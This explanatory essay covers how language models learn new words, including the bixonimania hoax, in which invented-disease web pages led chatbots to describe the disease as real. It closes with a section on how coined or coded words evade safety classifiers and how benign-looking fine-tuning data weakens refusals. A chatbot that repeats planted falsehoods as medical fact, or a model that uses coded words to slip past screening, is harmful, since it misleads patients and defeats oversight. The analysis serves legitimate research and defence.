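For input embeddings, the best variant used the plain average, scaled to the typical length of existing Hindi embeddings. For output embeddings, it gave pieces with more letters more weight. In the example, "ologist" has 7 of the 13 letters, so it would get 7/13 of the weight, which gives a weighted average of (0.62, 0.20).

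The loss before training does not reliably predict later results. The small network started out worse than the average of Hindi tokens but soon did much better. Good initialization also matters less as training goes on. On a Hindi knowledge test, the best variant's lead over the average of all tokens fell from 25 points after 500 steps to 6 points after 3,500. After a longer run of about 50 billion tokens, the expanded model scored 63.8% on this test and the original model 63.6%. As with LFM2, the main benefit was efficiency, since Hindi text took 36% fewer tokens.

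Churchill and Skiena tried to add single tokens to Llama 3.2 1B, without training the model, for characters that its tokenizer splits. They fitted a linear regression that predicts a token's input embedding from the model's hidden state at a chosen layer. To get a new token's embedding, they applied the regression to the average hidden state of the character's pieces. They tested the new tokens by measuring how similar the model's final hidden state was to the one produced by the original pieces.

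The regression worked best at the input, before any layer, where it amounts to plain averaging. The average similarity there was 0.81, compared with 0.72 after the first layer and 0.33 after the last. The researchers caution that high similarity does not guarantee good answers.

### New tokens as mixtures of old ones

An average of pieces is one way to mix existing embeddings, but another mixture might suit the word better. For "dermatologist", it might draw on "doctor" and "skin". Pethkar, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory as a Markov Matrix*, define the right mixture for a new token *u* by the condition

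*f*(*E*ᵀ*α*) = *q*

where *E* is the table of existing embeddings and *α* is a list of weights, one for each existing token. *E*ᵀ*α* is the weighted sum of the embeddings, *f* turns an embedding into probabilities for the next token, and *q* contains the correct probabilities after *u*. In other words, a mixture is right if the model continues the text after it as it should after the new word. For the average of pieces, *α* is 1/3 for "der", "mat" and "ologist" and 0 for every other token.

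If a mixture of *s* existing tokens is enough to represent a new token, the number of examples needed to learn it grows roughly in proportion to *s* and depends very little on vocabulary size. So a word close in meaning to a few existing words should take few examples to learn. The main proof assumes that each token depends only on the one before it, which is a drastic simplification of a language model.

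The experiments don't test the mixture directly, because Pethkar and colleagues trained the new embedding and never calculated the weights. In one experiment, they taught Llama-3.2-3B a new symbol for multiplication. After 1,000 examples, the model solved 81.4% of problems with the new symbol and 63.5% with the ordinary "*". They suggest that the new embedding combines several ways of expressing multiplication. It may also have learned something else from the examples, such as the form of the answers.

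Training the whole model on the same examples reduced its accuracy on addition from 100% to zero, because the model multiplied the numbers instead. Training only the new embedding left addition intact.

### Why a vocabulary takes so much more text

Neologism learning used 2,100 examples to teach a word for one concept, while the first stage of the LFM2 expansion used 600 billion tokens. Most of the difference comes from the number of words added. The expansion added 61,866 tokens, so it used about 9.7 million tokens of text for each. The example answers for a single neologism totaled between about 190,000 words, for short answers, and 3.2 million, for long ones. The expansion therefore used a few times to a few dozen times as much text per new word.

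A model only had to read the word for flattery, but it also has to write new tokens such as "dermatologist" in the right places and nowhere else. It can still spell "dermatologist" with its old tokens, starting with "der", so the word's probability is split between "der" and the new token. Suppose a model continues "I have an appointment with my" with "dentist" at a probability of 0.35, "dermatologist" at 0.30 and "der" at 0.25. The most likely next token is "dentist", although the two ways of starting "dermatologist" add up to 0.55. Churchill and Skiena call this vote-splitting.

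A vocabulary token also has to work in stories, questions and lists, next to thousands of other words, whereas a neologism's training prompts mostly repeated one kind of request. Many tokens are rare, so a developer needs a lot of text to include enough examples of each.

Billions of tokens are not strictly necessary, however. Joshi and colleagues saw most of their improvement within about four billion tokens, and Smith and colleagues did not look for the minimum. They cite work by Yamaguchi, Villavicencio and Aletras (2026), who got competitive results in a new language with about ten megabytes of text.

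### Tokens with too little training

A token can be in the vocabulary but almost absent from the model's training text. This happens when developers build the tokenizer from text that differs from the training text, or when a merge leaves a fragment behind. In the earlier example, "dermat" would remain in the vocabulary but hardly ever occur outside "dermatologist".

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, searched for under-trained tokens in a wide range of models. Many training methods steadily shrink embeddings that the model doesn't use, so they looked for unusually short ones. They then prompted the model to repeat each of these tokens, and counted a token as a failure if the model never gave it a probability of at least 1%. Typically, 0.1–1% of a vocabulary failed.

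Some under-trained tokens came from vocabulary expansions. For example, a Japanese vocabulary that the company Rakuten added to a model contained the name of Waseda University without its first character. Others reflect quirks of the text used to train the tokenizer. In StarCoder2, a model for writing code, 44% of under-trained tokens are variable names or parts of them, according to *From Where Words Come* (2026).

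OpenAI's models before GPT-4o often responded to such a token with invented text and then could not tell that text apart from the original. Sometimes they repeated themselves endlessly. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) credits Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins as the first to document these tokens systematically, in 2023. The tokens they found had embeddings clustered near the centre of all embeddings. A new token also starts there when its embedding is set to the average of all the others.

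Newer models still have trouble with some tokens. Tang and colleagues tested every token in ten models and found that 12–20% failed at least one of three tasks: repeating the token, spelling it, and counting its characters. This category is much broader than under-trained tokens, since a model may use a word correctly and still miscount its letters. But some failures affect meaning. One model described a game about building forts when asked about "fortawesome", and correctly described a library of icons when the name was written "fort awesome".

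Tang and colleagues repaired an average of 85% of these tokens without changing the model, by replacing each one at the input with the sequence of other tokens that worked best. When a token's embedding is poor, the model can often still infer the word from its pieces.

### How much meaning an embedding has to hold

Bochkov (2026), in *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?*, trained models whose input embeddings contained no learned meaning. He numbered 49,152 tokens, wrote each number as 16 binary digits and repeated the digits 128 times to fill the model's input. Token 5's code starts 1, 0, 1 and token 7's starts 1, 1, 1, whatever the tokens mean. He kept the codes fixed and trained the layers and output embeddings as usual, on 100 billion tokens.

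| | Learned embeddings | Four versions of fixed codes |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a sensible continuation | 57.8% | 51.4–53.3% |
| Physical common sense | 72.7% | 70.5–71.5% |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | 47.7% | 42.3–44.5% |

Learned embeddings helped, but the models with fixed codes still did far better than guessing. Bochkov trained only one model of each kind at this size, so small differences between them mean little. In a smaller experiment with three runs of each, the models with fixed codes predicted text slightly better than those with learned embeddings. An input embedding therefore only has to identify the token, as long as the model's layers can learn what the token means.

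In a frozen model, the layers can't change, so the new embedding has to hold everything the model learns about the word. The second stage of the LFM2 expansion also trains the layers, so they may store part of what the model learns about a new token, and deleting the token's embedding might not remove all of it.

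## Bixonimania: an invented disease that chatbots repeated

In the experiments so far, researchers controlled a model's prompt or its training. Outsiders can also get a new word into a chatbot's answers by publishing a few web pages. In 2024 a Swedish team did this with "bixonimania", an eye condition they had made up. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, led the project.

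| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-March 2024 | The team publishes its first blog post about bixonimania |
| 13 April 2024 | Microsoft's Copilot describes the condition as real |
| 26 April 2024 | The first bogus paper appears online |
| 6 May 2024 | The second bogus paper appears online |
| 27 November 2024 | A medical journal publishes a study that cites the second paper |
| 30 March 2026 | The journal retracts the study |
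| 7 April 2026 | Chris Stokel-Walker reports the hoax in *Nature* |
| 10 April 2026 | The server withdraws the second paper |

Osmanovic Thunström got the idea while teaching health students, few of whom knew where language models get their training text. She explained in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that she wanted a case students could follow from one loose mention of a condition to a "full-blown disease". According to ThePrint's *Researchers published fake studies on a made-up disease. AI fell for it* (2026), she chose a mild condition to limit any harm and consulted an ethics adviser first. She also gave the name the ending "-mania", which doctors use only in psychiatry.

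### Two papers full of warnings

The team published two posts on the blogging site Medium and two papers on Preprints.org, a server for research that has not been peer reviewed. Both papers describe a rare discolouration of the eyelids and attribute it to blue light.

*Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024) reports a program that recognises the condition in photographs with 92% accuracy, and calls this "an impressive feat as this entire paper is made up". *Bixonimania* (2024) reports a trial on "fifty made-up individuals". The lead author of both is Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, whose name roughly means "the lying loser", and one of the funders is the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation. The papers also contain less obvious mistakes, such as giving the wavelength of blue light as 500–700 nanometres, which is the range from green to red. The trial sorts people into skin types Q to Z on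 a medical scale that runs from I to VI.

A hurried reader could still take the papers as genuine, because neither abstract includes an admission that the research is invented, and most of the text reads like an ordinary medical paper. The reference lists include imaginary earlier studies, such as one from 2023 on "bixonimania management", which make it look as if the word was already in use. A program given only the abstract, or an extract from the introduction, would not receive the admission.

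### The first answers

In April 2024, Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini said too much blue light caused it and advised seeing an ophthalmologist. The AI search engine Perplexity said it affected one person in 90,000. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched the condition. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that some of these answers were to questions that named bixonimania, and others were to questions about blue light and eyelid colour.

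Questions about symptoms are more worrying than questions about bixonimania by name, because patients wouldn't ask about a disease they had never heard of. But when Osmanovic Thunström described pink eyelids to a chatbot, it first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. It mentioned bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and brought up long hours at a screen, and even then it listed other pigment disorders first.

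### A citation in a medical journal

The word next entered the medical literature. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) reports a study of 250 people with dark circles around their eyes at a hospital in northern India. Patients with severe dark circles spent an average of 6.6 hours a day at a screen, compared with 3.1 hours for those with mild ones. In discussing this result, the researchers called bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition and linked it to blue light, citing the second bogus paper.

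The peer-reviewed journal *Cureus* published the study. No one has established how the reference got into the study. The researchers may have read only the abstract, or an AI tool may have suggested the paper. The claim also suited their finding about screens, so they would have had little reason to check it.

*Cureus* retracted the study after *Nature* asked about it, as Tangermann reports in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*. In *Retraction* (2026), the editor listed three irrelevant references, "including one reference to a fictitious disease", and wrote that the staff no longer trusted the work. The study's authors disagreed with the decision. Eleven days after the retraction, Preprints.org withdrew *Bixonimania*, which it had posted nearly two years earlier, because of its "fabricated and non-authentic content". The server has since taken down the other paper too.

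Osmanovic Thunström believes that the citation made chatbots more likely to treat the condition as real. One chatbot answer from March 2026, which called bixonimania a "proposed subtype of periorbital melanosis", is weak evidence that she is right. The bogus papers never use the word "melanosis", while the *Cureus* study uses it throughout. But "melanosis" is a standard medical term, so the chatbot could have used it without access to the study.

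### Search or training

A chatbot could have learned the word in two ways. If it searches the web, it can find a page about bixonimania while answering and add the text to its prompt. The model then learns the word in context. A model without search can know the word only from its training. TechRadar's *The ultimate AI search face-off* compares such a model to a brilliant friend who has just woken from a long coma and doesn't know what happened during it.

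Many accounts of the case attribute the false answers to training. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease*, an AI-generated entry in an incident database, calls them "a direct consequence of their training data". Osmanovic Thunström planned the project around Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages that many developers train models on, but she also says that chatbots now read the web in real time.

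At least the first answers more likely came from web search than from training. Kumar (2026), in *AI medical misinformation fooled every major chatbot*, dates Copilot's answer to 13 April 2024, about four weeks after the first blog post. Developers usually stop collecting training text months before they release a model, so four weeks is almost certainly too short for Copilot's model to have learned the word in training. Copilot was also part of Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and Perplexity is a search engine. The route is less clear for Gemini and ChatGPT because accounts of the case do not record whether they were searching the web at the time.

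If Kumar's date for Copilot's answer is right, that answer can have come only from the blog posts, not from the fake research papers usually said to have fooled the chatbots. The team submitted its first paper on 15 April, two days after the answer, and *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* did not go online until 26 April. Kumar wrongly dates the paper to 15 March, which is closer to the date of the first blog post, but ThePrint also places the first answers in mid-April, before either paper was online.

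The bixonimania test did not rule out another possibility, that a chatbot found nothing about the disease and made up an answer. In August 2025 a team at Mount Sinai, a New York health system, reported a test in which it gave leading language models fictional patient cases, each containing one invented medical term. According to a summary on the claim-checking site Lenz, the models repeated the terms and often explained them with confidence. The bixonimania team could easily have run a similar control by asking the same chatbots about a second invented disease that it had never mentioned online.

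Without that control, the evidence has to come from the details of each answer. Copilot's "intriguing and relatively rare condition" would fit any unfamiliar disease name, so it is weak evidence that Copilot drew on any text about bixonimania. Gemini's mention of blue light is stronger evidence because nothing in the name suggests it, although the user's question may have mentioned it. Perplexity's figure of one in 90,000 is the strongest evidence, because it is in the abstract of the first paper and a model is very unlikely to have guessed it. If Perplexity gave that answer before 26 April, the figure must already have been in a blog post. One post was titled "How many people suffer from Bixonimania?"

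By March 2026, many models had training text from after spring 2024, so the word could have reached them through training or a web search. When *Nature* asked ChatGPT about bixonimania that month, the answer was that it was "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label". A few days later, ChatGPT's answer was that the condition was real. Retraining is unlikely to explain such a quick reversal. Different search results, a different question or the randomness in how a model picks words could each have caused it.

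Researchers could check whether any model had learned the word in training by comparing its answers about bixonimania with search switched on and off, and by putting the same question to an older model whose training text ended before March 2024. Osmanovic Thunström describes informal questioning but neither of these comparisons, so it remains unknown whether training played any part.

### Why a rare name is easy to capture

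Osmanovic Thunström did not expect even the blog posts to have an effect, because there were so few of them. But a few pages can be enough for a name that no one else uses. What matters is less the number of false pages than their share of everything written about the word:

share = false pages / (false pages + accurate pages)

In May 2024, the only pages about bixonimania were the team's four false ones, so the false share was 100%. If the team had instead published four pages claiming that blue light causes conjunctivitis, and 99,996 accurate pages about conjunctivitis had already existed, the false share would have been 4 / 100,000, or 0.004%. A search engine ranks pages rather than picking them at random, so a narrow question might still have brought up one of the four. But the chatbot would probably have found accurate pages too, and it would already have learned a good deal about conjunctivitis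 in training.

A chatbot that searches for "bixonimania" and finds four pages that all treat it as a disease has no text that contradicts them, because nobody writes a page to deny a disease that nobody has heard of. To doubt the disease, the chatbot would have to recognize the jokes or treat the lack of other sources as a warning. The symptom questions fit this explanation. Questions that used the name matched only the team's pages, but when Osmanovic Thunström described pink eyelids, the description also matched the many pages about conjunctivitis and allergies, and bixonimania came last.

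A rare name has the same weakness in training, because a model learns the word only from the texts that contain it. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that a few hundred training documents can attach a behaviour to a rare string, and that larger models do not need many more. A few hundred documents is far more than four pages, although copies of a page and articles that discuss it add to the count. This difference is another reason to think that the answers of April 2024 came from search.

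### Falsehoods in a doctor's style

The style of a text also affects whether a model accepts it as true. In a January 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Omar and colleagues gave 20 language models false medical information in different styles. The models accepted and elaborated on it more often when it looked like a clinical paper or a hospital discharge note than a social media post, according to Nurse.org's *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease*. Omar told *Nature* that the rate rises "when the text looks professional and written as a doctor writes".

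This is a reasonable habit to learn from text, because hospital notes are right far more often than anonymous posts. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that their model similarly came to rely more on definitions with a tag that had usually marked true ones. The habit fails when false claims are written in the style of a reliable source, as they were in the bogus papers. It may explain why chatbots kept accepting bixonimania after May 2024, but it explains less about Copilot's first answer if only blog posts were online by then.

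Kumar, a hospital doctor, considers restricting medical chatbots to a handful of reputable journals, but warns that this might limit the information available to them. A looser rule that allowed any peer-reviewed source would not have excluded bixonimania. A chatbot following it could have cited the *Cureus* study from November 2024 until its retraction sixteen months later.

### How the answers changed

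After the *Nature* feature appeared, many chatbots began to answer that bixonimania was fictional. Kumar writes that companies "immediately updated their database", but search is a simpler explanation. Dozens of pages now called the disease a hoax, and any chatbot that looked up the name would find them. For a chatbot that searches, correcting the meaning of a rare name is therefore about as easy as planting a false one. A model without search may keep the old meaning until its developer trains a new model.

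OpenAI told *Nature* that its technology had become better at giving safe and accurate medical information. That may be true, but researchers can no longer use bixonimania to test it, because a model can now give the right answer by repeating the news. A fair test of a current chatbot would need a new invented disease and the control that the first test lacked.

The case also doesn't measure harm. According to Nurse.org's headline, ChatGPT diagnosed bixonimania "to thousands", but the article includes no count of such answers, and Osmanovic Thunström had picked a condition unlikely to hurt anyone. The correction happened because she wanted people to find out that the disease was invented and a journalist wrote about it. Someone who invented a disease to sell a cure would not put jokes in the papers, and might never attract the kind of articles that corrected the chatbots.

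## How a new word takes on approval or disapproval

The papers on bixonimania spread a false claim about what exists. A new word can also spread an attitude, even if every statement that contains it is true. Someone who reads five passages in which criminals use a "plurk" to dig holes learns that a plurk is a kind of spade, but may also come to dislike plurks slightly. Psychologists have measured this effect in people since the 1950s.

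### Nonce words in pleasant and unpleasant company

Page (1969) describes a procedure developed by the psychologists Arthur and Carolyn Staats. Participants saw six words, each followed by a spoken word. One of the six always came before pleasant words, one before unpleasant words and the other four before neutral words. Participants then rated all six from pleasant to unpleasant. In the earliest version, from 1957, the words they saw were nonsense syllables.

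The Staatses excluded participants who reported noticing the pairing, because those participants might have given the ratings they thought the experimenters wanted. In *Extinction of conditioned meaning*, the learned attitude weakened after people saw the syllables another 5 or 15 times without the paired words.

Snefjella, Lana and Kuperman (2020), in *How emotion is learned*, used a test closer to ordinary reading. Participants read nine made-up words, each in five short passages that shared the same mood. One passage had three versions, in which friends were planting flowers, people were working on some grounds, or murderers had to dispose of a body. Each version ended with "They used a plurk to dig a hole."

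A plurk is the same tool in every version, so a difference in attitude can't come from what the word refers to. Each nonce word also appeared in pleasant passages for some participants and in neutral or unpleasant ones for others, so its spelling can't explain the result either. After reading, participants rated how each word made them feel, from 1 (sad or unpleasant) to 9 (happy or pleasant). The table shows the average ratings for two of the three sets of passages. A separate group had rated the passages themselves, and the "passage gap" is the difference between their ratings of the pleasant and unpleasant ones.

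| | Passage gap | Word in unpleasant passages | In neutral passages | In pleasant passages | Word gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set, laboratory | 3.56 | 4.95 | 5.45 | 5.87 | 0.92 |
| First set, online | 3.56 | 5.04 | 5.53 | 5.77 | 0.73 |
| Third set, online | 4.61 | 5.69 | 5.92 | 6.10 | 0.41 |

Roughly a tenth to a quarter of the difference in mood carried over to the word. The effect is small, but it came from only five encounters, and with the first set it was still present a week later.

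The second set produced no reliable difference between words from pleasant and unpleasant passages. Snefjella and colleagues had made these passages longer and easier to read. They suggest that the moods may not have differed enough, or that readers rely less on mood when they have better clues to a word's meaning. The first explanation fits the data poorly. The difference in mood between pleasant and unpleasant passages was 3.21 in the second set, not much smaller than in the first, and the third set had the largest difference but a weaker effect than the first. It remains unclear when a word will pick up the mood of the passage around it.

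Participants also remembered the meanings of words better if they rated those words as pleasant. In one test, they matched 20–30% of the words they liked least to the right definition, and 60–70% of the words they liked most. The researchers conclude that pleasant contexts help people learn. However, this analysis used each person's own rating of the word, and the results were less reliable when it used the type of passage instead. Remembering what a word means may also make people like it more.

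### Attitude or meaning?

In *Learning new words via reading*, Dong, Mak and colleagues (2024) tested adjectives by giving 76 adults two short stories for each of 30 nonce words, with sentences such as "I had a plarous argument with my friend today." Participants then wrote an English word that matched each new word's meaning, and the researchers looked up how pleasant people find that word. The average pleasantness rating was 4.89 for adjectives from negative stories, 5.62 for neutral stories and 5.98 for positive stories.

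A day later, participants had to say directly whether each adjective was positive, neutral or negative. They were right 42% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, and only 37% of the time for the negative words. Forgetting probably explains part of these low scores, but people may also draw on an attitude when choosing words without being able to report it accurately.

This experiment separates attitude from reference less cleanly than the one with the digging tool. "Plarous" might mean "heated" or "bitter", which would tell a reader what kind of argument it was, whereas unpleasantness is not part of the definition of a digging tool.

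Lana (2021) found that mood carried over to new words for concrete things but not to new words for abstract ones. Many political labels are abstract, so they may not pick up attitudes the way "plurk" does.

### Semantic prosody

Familiar words also take on approval or disapproval from the words around them, which linguists call semantic prosody. "Cause" and "produce" can both mean "bring about", but people mostly write about causing harm, damage or war, while the things they write about producing are neutral on average. People rate the two words similarly when they see them alone, at 5.26 for "cause" and 5.63 for "produce".

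One way to measure semantic prosody is to average the pleasantness of the words that surround each occurrence:

prosody(*w*) = average over all occurrences of *w* of the mean pleasantness of the nearby words

If the words around "dax" average 6.5 in one sentence, 3.0 in another and 2.5 in a third, its prosody is the mean of those scores, 4.0. A word's prosody can differ a good deal from how people rate the word itself. Snefjella and colleagues note that people find "rewarding" much more pleasant than the passages where it usually occurs, and "motherless" much less pleasant than its usual passages.

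David Hauser and Norbert Schwarz showed in 2016 that semantic prosody affects judgement. People who read about an unfamiliar medical outcome thought it was worse if something had "caused" it than if something had "produced" it. Hauser and Schwarz later found that people thought less well of a person who had "utterly changed" than of one who had "totally changed". "Utterly" tends to occur with words such as "ridiculous" and "alone".

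These comparisons use words with long histories, so other differences may contribute. For example, "cause" may suggest blame more strongly than "produce". The experiments with nonce words avoid this problem because the researchers choose each word's neighbours.

The prosody of a new word is as easy to control as the name "bixonimania" was. Ten hostile sentences would hardly change the prosody of "cause", because so many other sentences contain it, but they would completely determine the prosody of a new word that appears nowhere else.

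A single rating per word can also be misleading. In *Mixed Feelings, Single Polarity* (Öhman and Mohammad, 2026), students judged 50 familiar words as positive, negative, both or neither, first alone and later in sentences. The judgement changed in 56.8% of comparisons. It changed in 19.9% of comparisons for control words, whose sentences the researchers had written to preserve the usual reading. They chose most of the other words because context was likely to change them, so the 56.8% figure does not describe English vocabulary in general. Still, a check of whether a coined word conveys approval or disapproval should cover several contexts. Models can also respond to associations that people don't notice, as when "unrivaled" made Gemma more flattering.

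### Persuasive definition

People can also deliberately change the attitude a word conveys or what it refers to. In 1938 the philosopher Charles L. Stevenson described persuasive definition, which gives a familiar word a new reference while keeping its emotional force. He imagined a community that called people "cultured" if they were widely read and knew the arts. Over time, the word became a compliment. A speaker who cared more about imagination then announced that "true" culture was imaginative sensitivity. If the listeners accepted this definition, they would transfer their admiration from the well-read to the imaginative, although the speaker had given no argument for doing so.

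The same technique works in a prompt. Suppose a company tells its chatbot that a "balanced" summary leaves out any complaint made by fewer than a hundred customers. If the chatbot follows this definition and calls its summary "balanced", readers who can't see the prompt will give the summary the approval they normally give to balance. The model may also keep associating "balanced" with approval, just as the usual order of the days of the week persisted when a prompt scrambled them.

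Conversely, a word can keep its reference while the attitude it expresses changes. The British newspaper the *Daily Mail* coined "suffragette" in 1906 to belittle militant campaigners for women's right to vote. The campaigners adopted the name and later used it as the title of their own newspaper. The word still referred to the same women, but it had become a term of pride. A definition such as "a woman who campaigned militantly for the vote" fits both uses, so checking it would not have revealed the change.

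### What a word's form suggests

A made-up word can suggest an attitude before anyone has used it in a sentence. Before their main experiments, Snefjella and colleagues asked 60 people to rate made-up words on a scale from 1 (sad) to 9 (pleasant). The nine words they kept ranged from 2.44 for "rotch" to 4.22 for "ceammy". This difference is about twice the largest effect of the passages.

The researchers do not explain the individual ratings, but "rotch" looks like "rotten" and "ceammy" like "creamy". The ratings can't show whether spelling or sound matters more, because the researchers kept only words that people rated about the same as similar-sounding alternative spellings, such as "plirk" and "plerk" for "plurk".

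These first impressions did not predict later ratings well. After people had read the passages, the average rating was close to 5 or higher in every condition, including the unpleasant one. Surprisingly, a word seemed more pleasant even after five passages about murderers and similar subjects, possibly because people tend to like things more once they are familiar. The two sets of ratings also came from different people in different circumstances.

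Wang and colleagues, who used "dax" in the Minnow experiments, caution that a pretrained model may also associate a nonce word's form with a meaning. "Dax" is also the name of Germany's main stock index. A model might likewise treat "ceammy" as a misspelling of "creamy" and give it that word's associations with texture and taste. An experiment that uses only one nonce word can't separate these associations from what the model learned from the text.

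### Pleasantness inside language models

A model could learn whether a new word expresses approval or disapproval only if it represents pleasantness in some form, and there is good evidence that models do. In *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, Grindrod and Grindrod (2025) studied the input embeddings of RoBERTa-base, a 2019 model that fills gaps in text. They grouped its 50,265 embeddings into 200 clusters by similarity and compared the clusters with people's ratings of how pleasant the words are.

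In 27 clusters, the ratings were distributed in a way that random selection would almost never produce. One of these clusters includes "horrible", "disgusting" and "terrible". Of its 340 rated words, 79% were rated below 4 for pleasantness on the nine-point scale, compared with 18% of all rated words in the model's vocabulary.

The researchers caution that a cluster may reflect another property that tends to accompany pleasantness. One cluster contains "massacre", "terrorism" and "harassment", which are unpleasant because of what they refer to. Another includes both "sadness" and "excitement", so it seems to group words for emotions whether they are pleasant or not. The study shows that embeddings contain information about pleasantness, but not that they represent approval separately from what a word refers to. It also covers only words that appeared throughout the model's pretraining. For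 a coined word made of several tokens, the model's layers would have to compute the attitude the word conveys.

Radwan, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked at those layers in *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*. They wrote nine very short stories, each for a different emotional category such as joy, anger or neutral, and had a model paraphrase each story 50 times. They ran the paraphrases through the open model Qwen3-4B and averaged its internal numbers for each story. They found the direction along which the nine averages differed most and oriented it so that joy was at the positive end.

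This direction also sorted film reviews, although the researchers had not used any reviews to find it. They measured its success by the chance that a randomly chosen positive review scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one:

AUC = *P*(score of a positive review > score of a negative review)

Random scores would give 0.5 and perfect sorting would give 1. The direction reached 0.832.

As a control, the researchers replaced every content word in the nine stories with a nonce word and kept the grammar and small words such as "the". When they used the direction from these altered stories, the AUC for film reviews fell to about 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. The original direction must therefore have come from what the words in the stories meant rather than from the sentence patterns.

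This control does not test whether models can learn a new word's attitude. The nonce words were in the stories that defined the direction, while the film reviews kept their ordinary wording. The altered stories had also lost all their other content words, so the model had almost nothing from which to infer an attitude. In the experiments with "plurk", by contrast, readers met one unknown word among many familiar ones.

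The direction also doesn't fully measure attitude. When Radwan and colleagues removed it from the model's internal numbers and trained a simple classifier on what was left, the classifier's AUC fell only from 0.909 to 0.907, so most of the information about sentiment was still present in the remaining numbers. A new word could therefore score as neutral along this direction and still lead a model to write about something with approval or contempt.

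### Testing whether a model learns the attitude

Neither of these studies taught a model a new word. The experiments with Minnow and "pilked" did, but they tested only what the word meant or whether it fitted a sentence, not whether it took on approval or disapproval. The design that Snefjella and colleagues used with people could be adapted to test this in models.

The main difficulty is that unpleasant passages could make everything a model writes next more unpleasant, whether or not it has learned anything about the new word. To control for this, a prompt could contain two made-up words, such as "plurk" for a digging tool and "blick" for a kitchen container. One version of the prompt would have pleasant passages about plurks and unpleasant ones about blicks, and a second version would swap the moods. Both versions have the same mix of moods, so the general mood of the prompt affects both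 words about equally.

The model's attitude to a word *w* could be measured by how it continues "The *w* was":

score(*w*) = log *p*("lovely") − log *p*("horrible")

A real test would average many such pairs of adjectives and leave all of them out of the passages, so that the model could not score well by copying. These scores are invented:

| | plurk | blick | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A (plurk pleasant, blick unpleasant) | 0.9 | −0.1 | 1.0 |
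| Version B (plurk unpleasant, blick pleasant) | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.2 |

The effect of the passages is half the change in the difference between versions:

learned attitude = (1.0 − (−0.2)) / 2 = 0.6

With natural logarithms, this means pleasant passages make "lovely" about 1.8 times as likely relative to "horrible" as unpleasant passages do. The average of the two differences, (1.0 − 0.2) / 2 = 0.4, is an advantage that "plurk" has in both versions, perhaps because of its spelling or because the model assigns more favorable words to digging tools than to kitchen containers. Further versions with the two objects' names swapped would distinguish between these explanations.

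The test should also look at the model's own writing, because Dong and colleagues' participants revealed more when they chose words than when they judged a word directly. For example, the model could write a news report about a shop that sells plurks, and people who did not know which version the model had read would rate how favourable the report was. The model would also have to explain equally well in both versions what a plurk is for. If its explanation stayed the same while its reports became more or less favourable, asking it for a definition would not be enough to find the attitude.

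Researchers could then fine-tune a model on the same passages, or train only an embedding for the new word, and repeat the test without the passages in the prompt, so that the prompt's mood could not cause any remaining difference. They could also add neutral passages to the training data a few at a time to see whether the attitude fades, as it did for the nonsense syllables, and how many passages that takes.

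## Why classifiers miss coined and coded words

Companies use classifiers to screen prompts, answers and training text. A classifier learns from labeled examples to sort text into categories such as harmful and harmless. A newly coined word appears in none of those examples, so the classifier has to label the text based on its other words. The same is largely true of a coded word, whose intended meaning insiders know but outsiders are likely to miss.

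### What a classifier receives

A typical classifier takes in a piece of text and outputs a probability, such as a 67% chance that the text is an insult. The operator chooses a threshold, and the system flags any text that scores above it. In training, the classifier learns which words and phrases tend to occur in insults. It hasn't learned this about a new word, and any associations it has with the word's pieces come from other words.

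Suppose a classifier that screens for workplace bullying receives the message "Tom is such a fendle", which could be praise or an insult. If an earlier message defined a fendle as someone who takes credit for a colleague's work, anyone who had read both messages would know it is an insult. The classifier cannot tell if it receives only the later message. It would also find little wrong with the earlier message, because the definition accuses nobody.

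Developers decide how much text a classifier receives. *Legilimens* (2024) distinguishes between checking the user's prompt, the model's response, and both together. But even the prompt and response together may leave out the definition of a coined word given ten messages earlier.

An existing word with a hidden second sense causes a different problem, because the classifier's training data contains many examples of the word but nearly all use its ordinary sense. Word lists also fail on these words. In *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media*, Carpenter, Samori and colleagues (2026) collected 5,895 tweets containing an everyday English word that is also slang for heroin, and only 28 were about opioids. A list that included the word would wrongly flag more than 99% of these tweets, but leaving it out would miss all 28.

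Screening training text is no easier. In January 2026, researchers reported that fine-tuning a model on harmless-looking text built around an invented word can weaken its refusals of harmful requests. The invented word may not be necessary, since ordinary instruction data also weakened refusals in many of the models tested in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026).

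### Five weak clues

A classifier that judges texts one at a time can also miss a pattern that is clear across several of them. Suppose a filter looks for new words that express approval, and its alarm threshold is 90%. Five posts each use the new word "velt" in a mildly favourable sentence, such as "She packed her velt first." Before reading the posts, the filter treats "velt" as equally likely to be an approving word or not, and each sentence is twice as likely to occur if it is. Each post alone raises the probability to only about 67%, so the filter flags none of them. If the posts are independent evidence, all five together raise the odds to 32 to 1, or about 97%, which is above the threshold.

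Each sentence doubles the odds:

odds after *n* sentences = starting odds × 2ⁿ

probability = odds / (1 + odds)

| Sentences pooled | Odds that "velt" is approving | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 4 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 5 | 32 to 1 | 97% |

Each sentence on its own gives 67%, so the filter flags none of them. A learner that combines the sentences passes 90% after the fourth and reaches 97% after the fifth. Language models combine evidence in roughly this way, because attention connects later uses of a word to earlier ones and fine-tuning accumulates small changes from many examples. A model could therefore learn an attitude from posts that each passed the filter. How closely real models follow this arithmetic is unknown.

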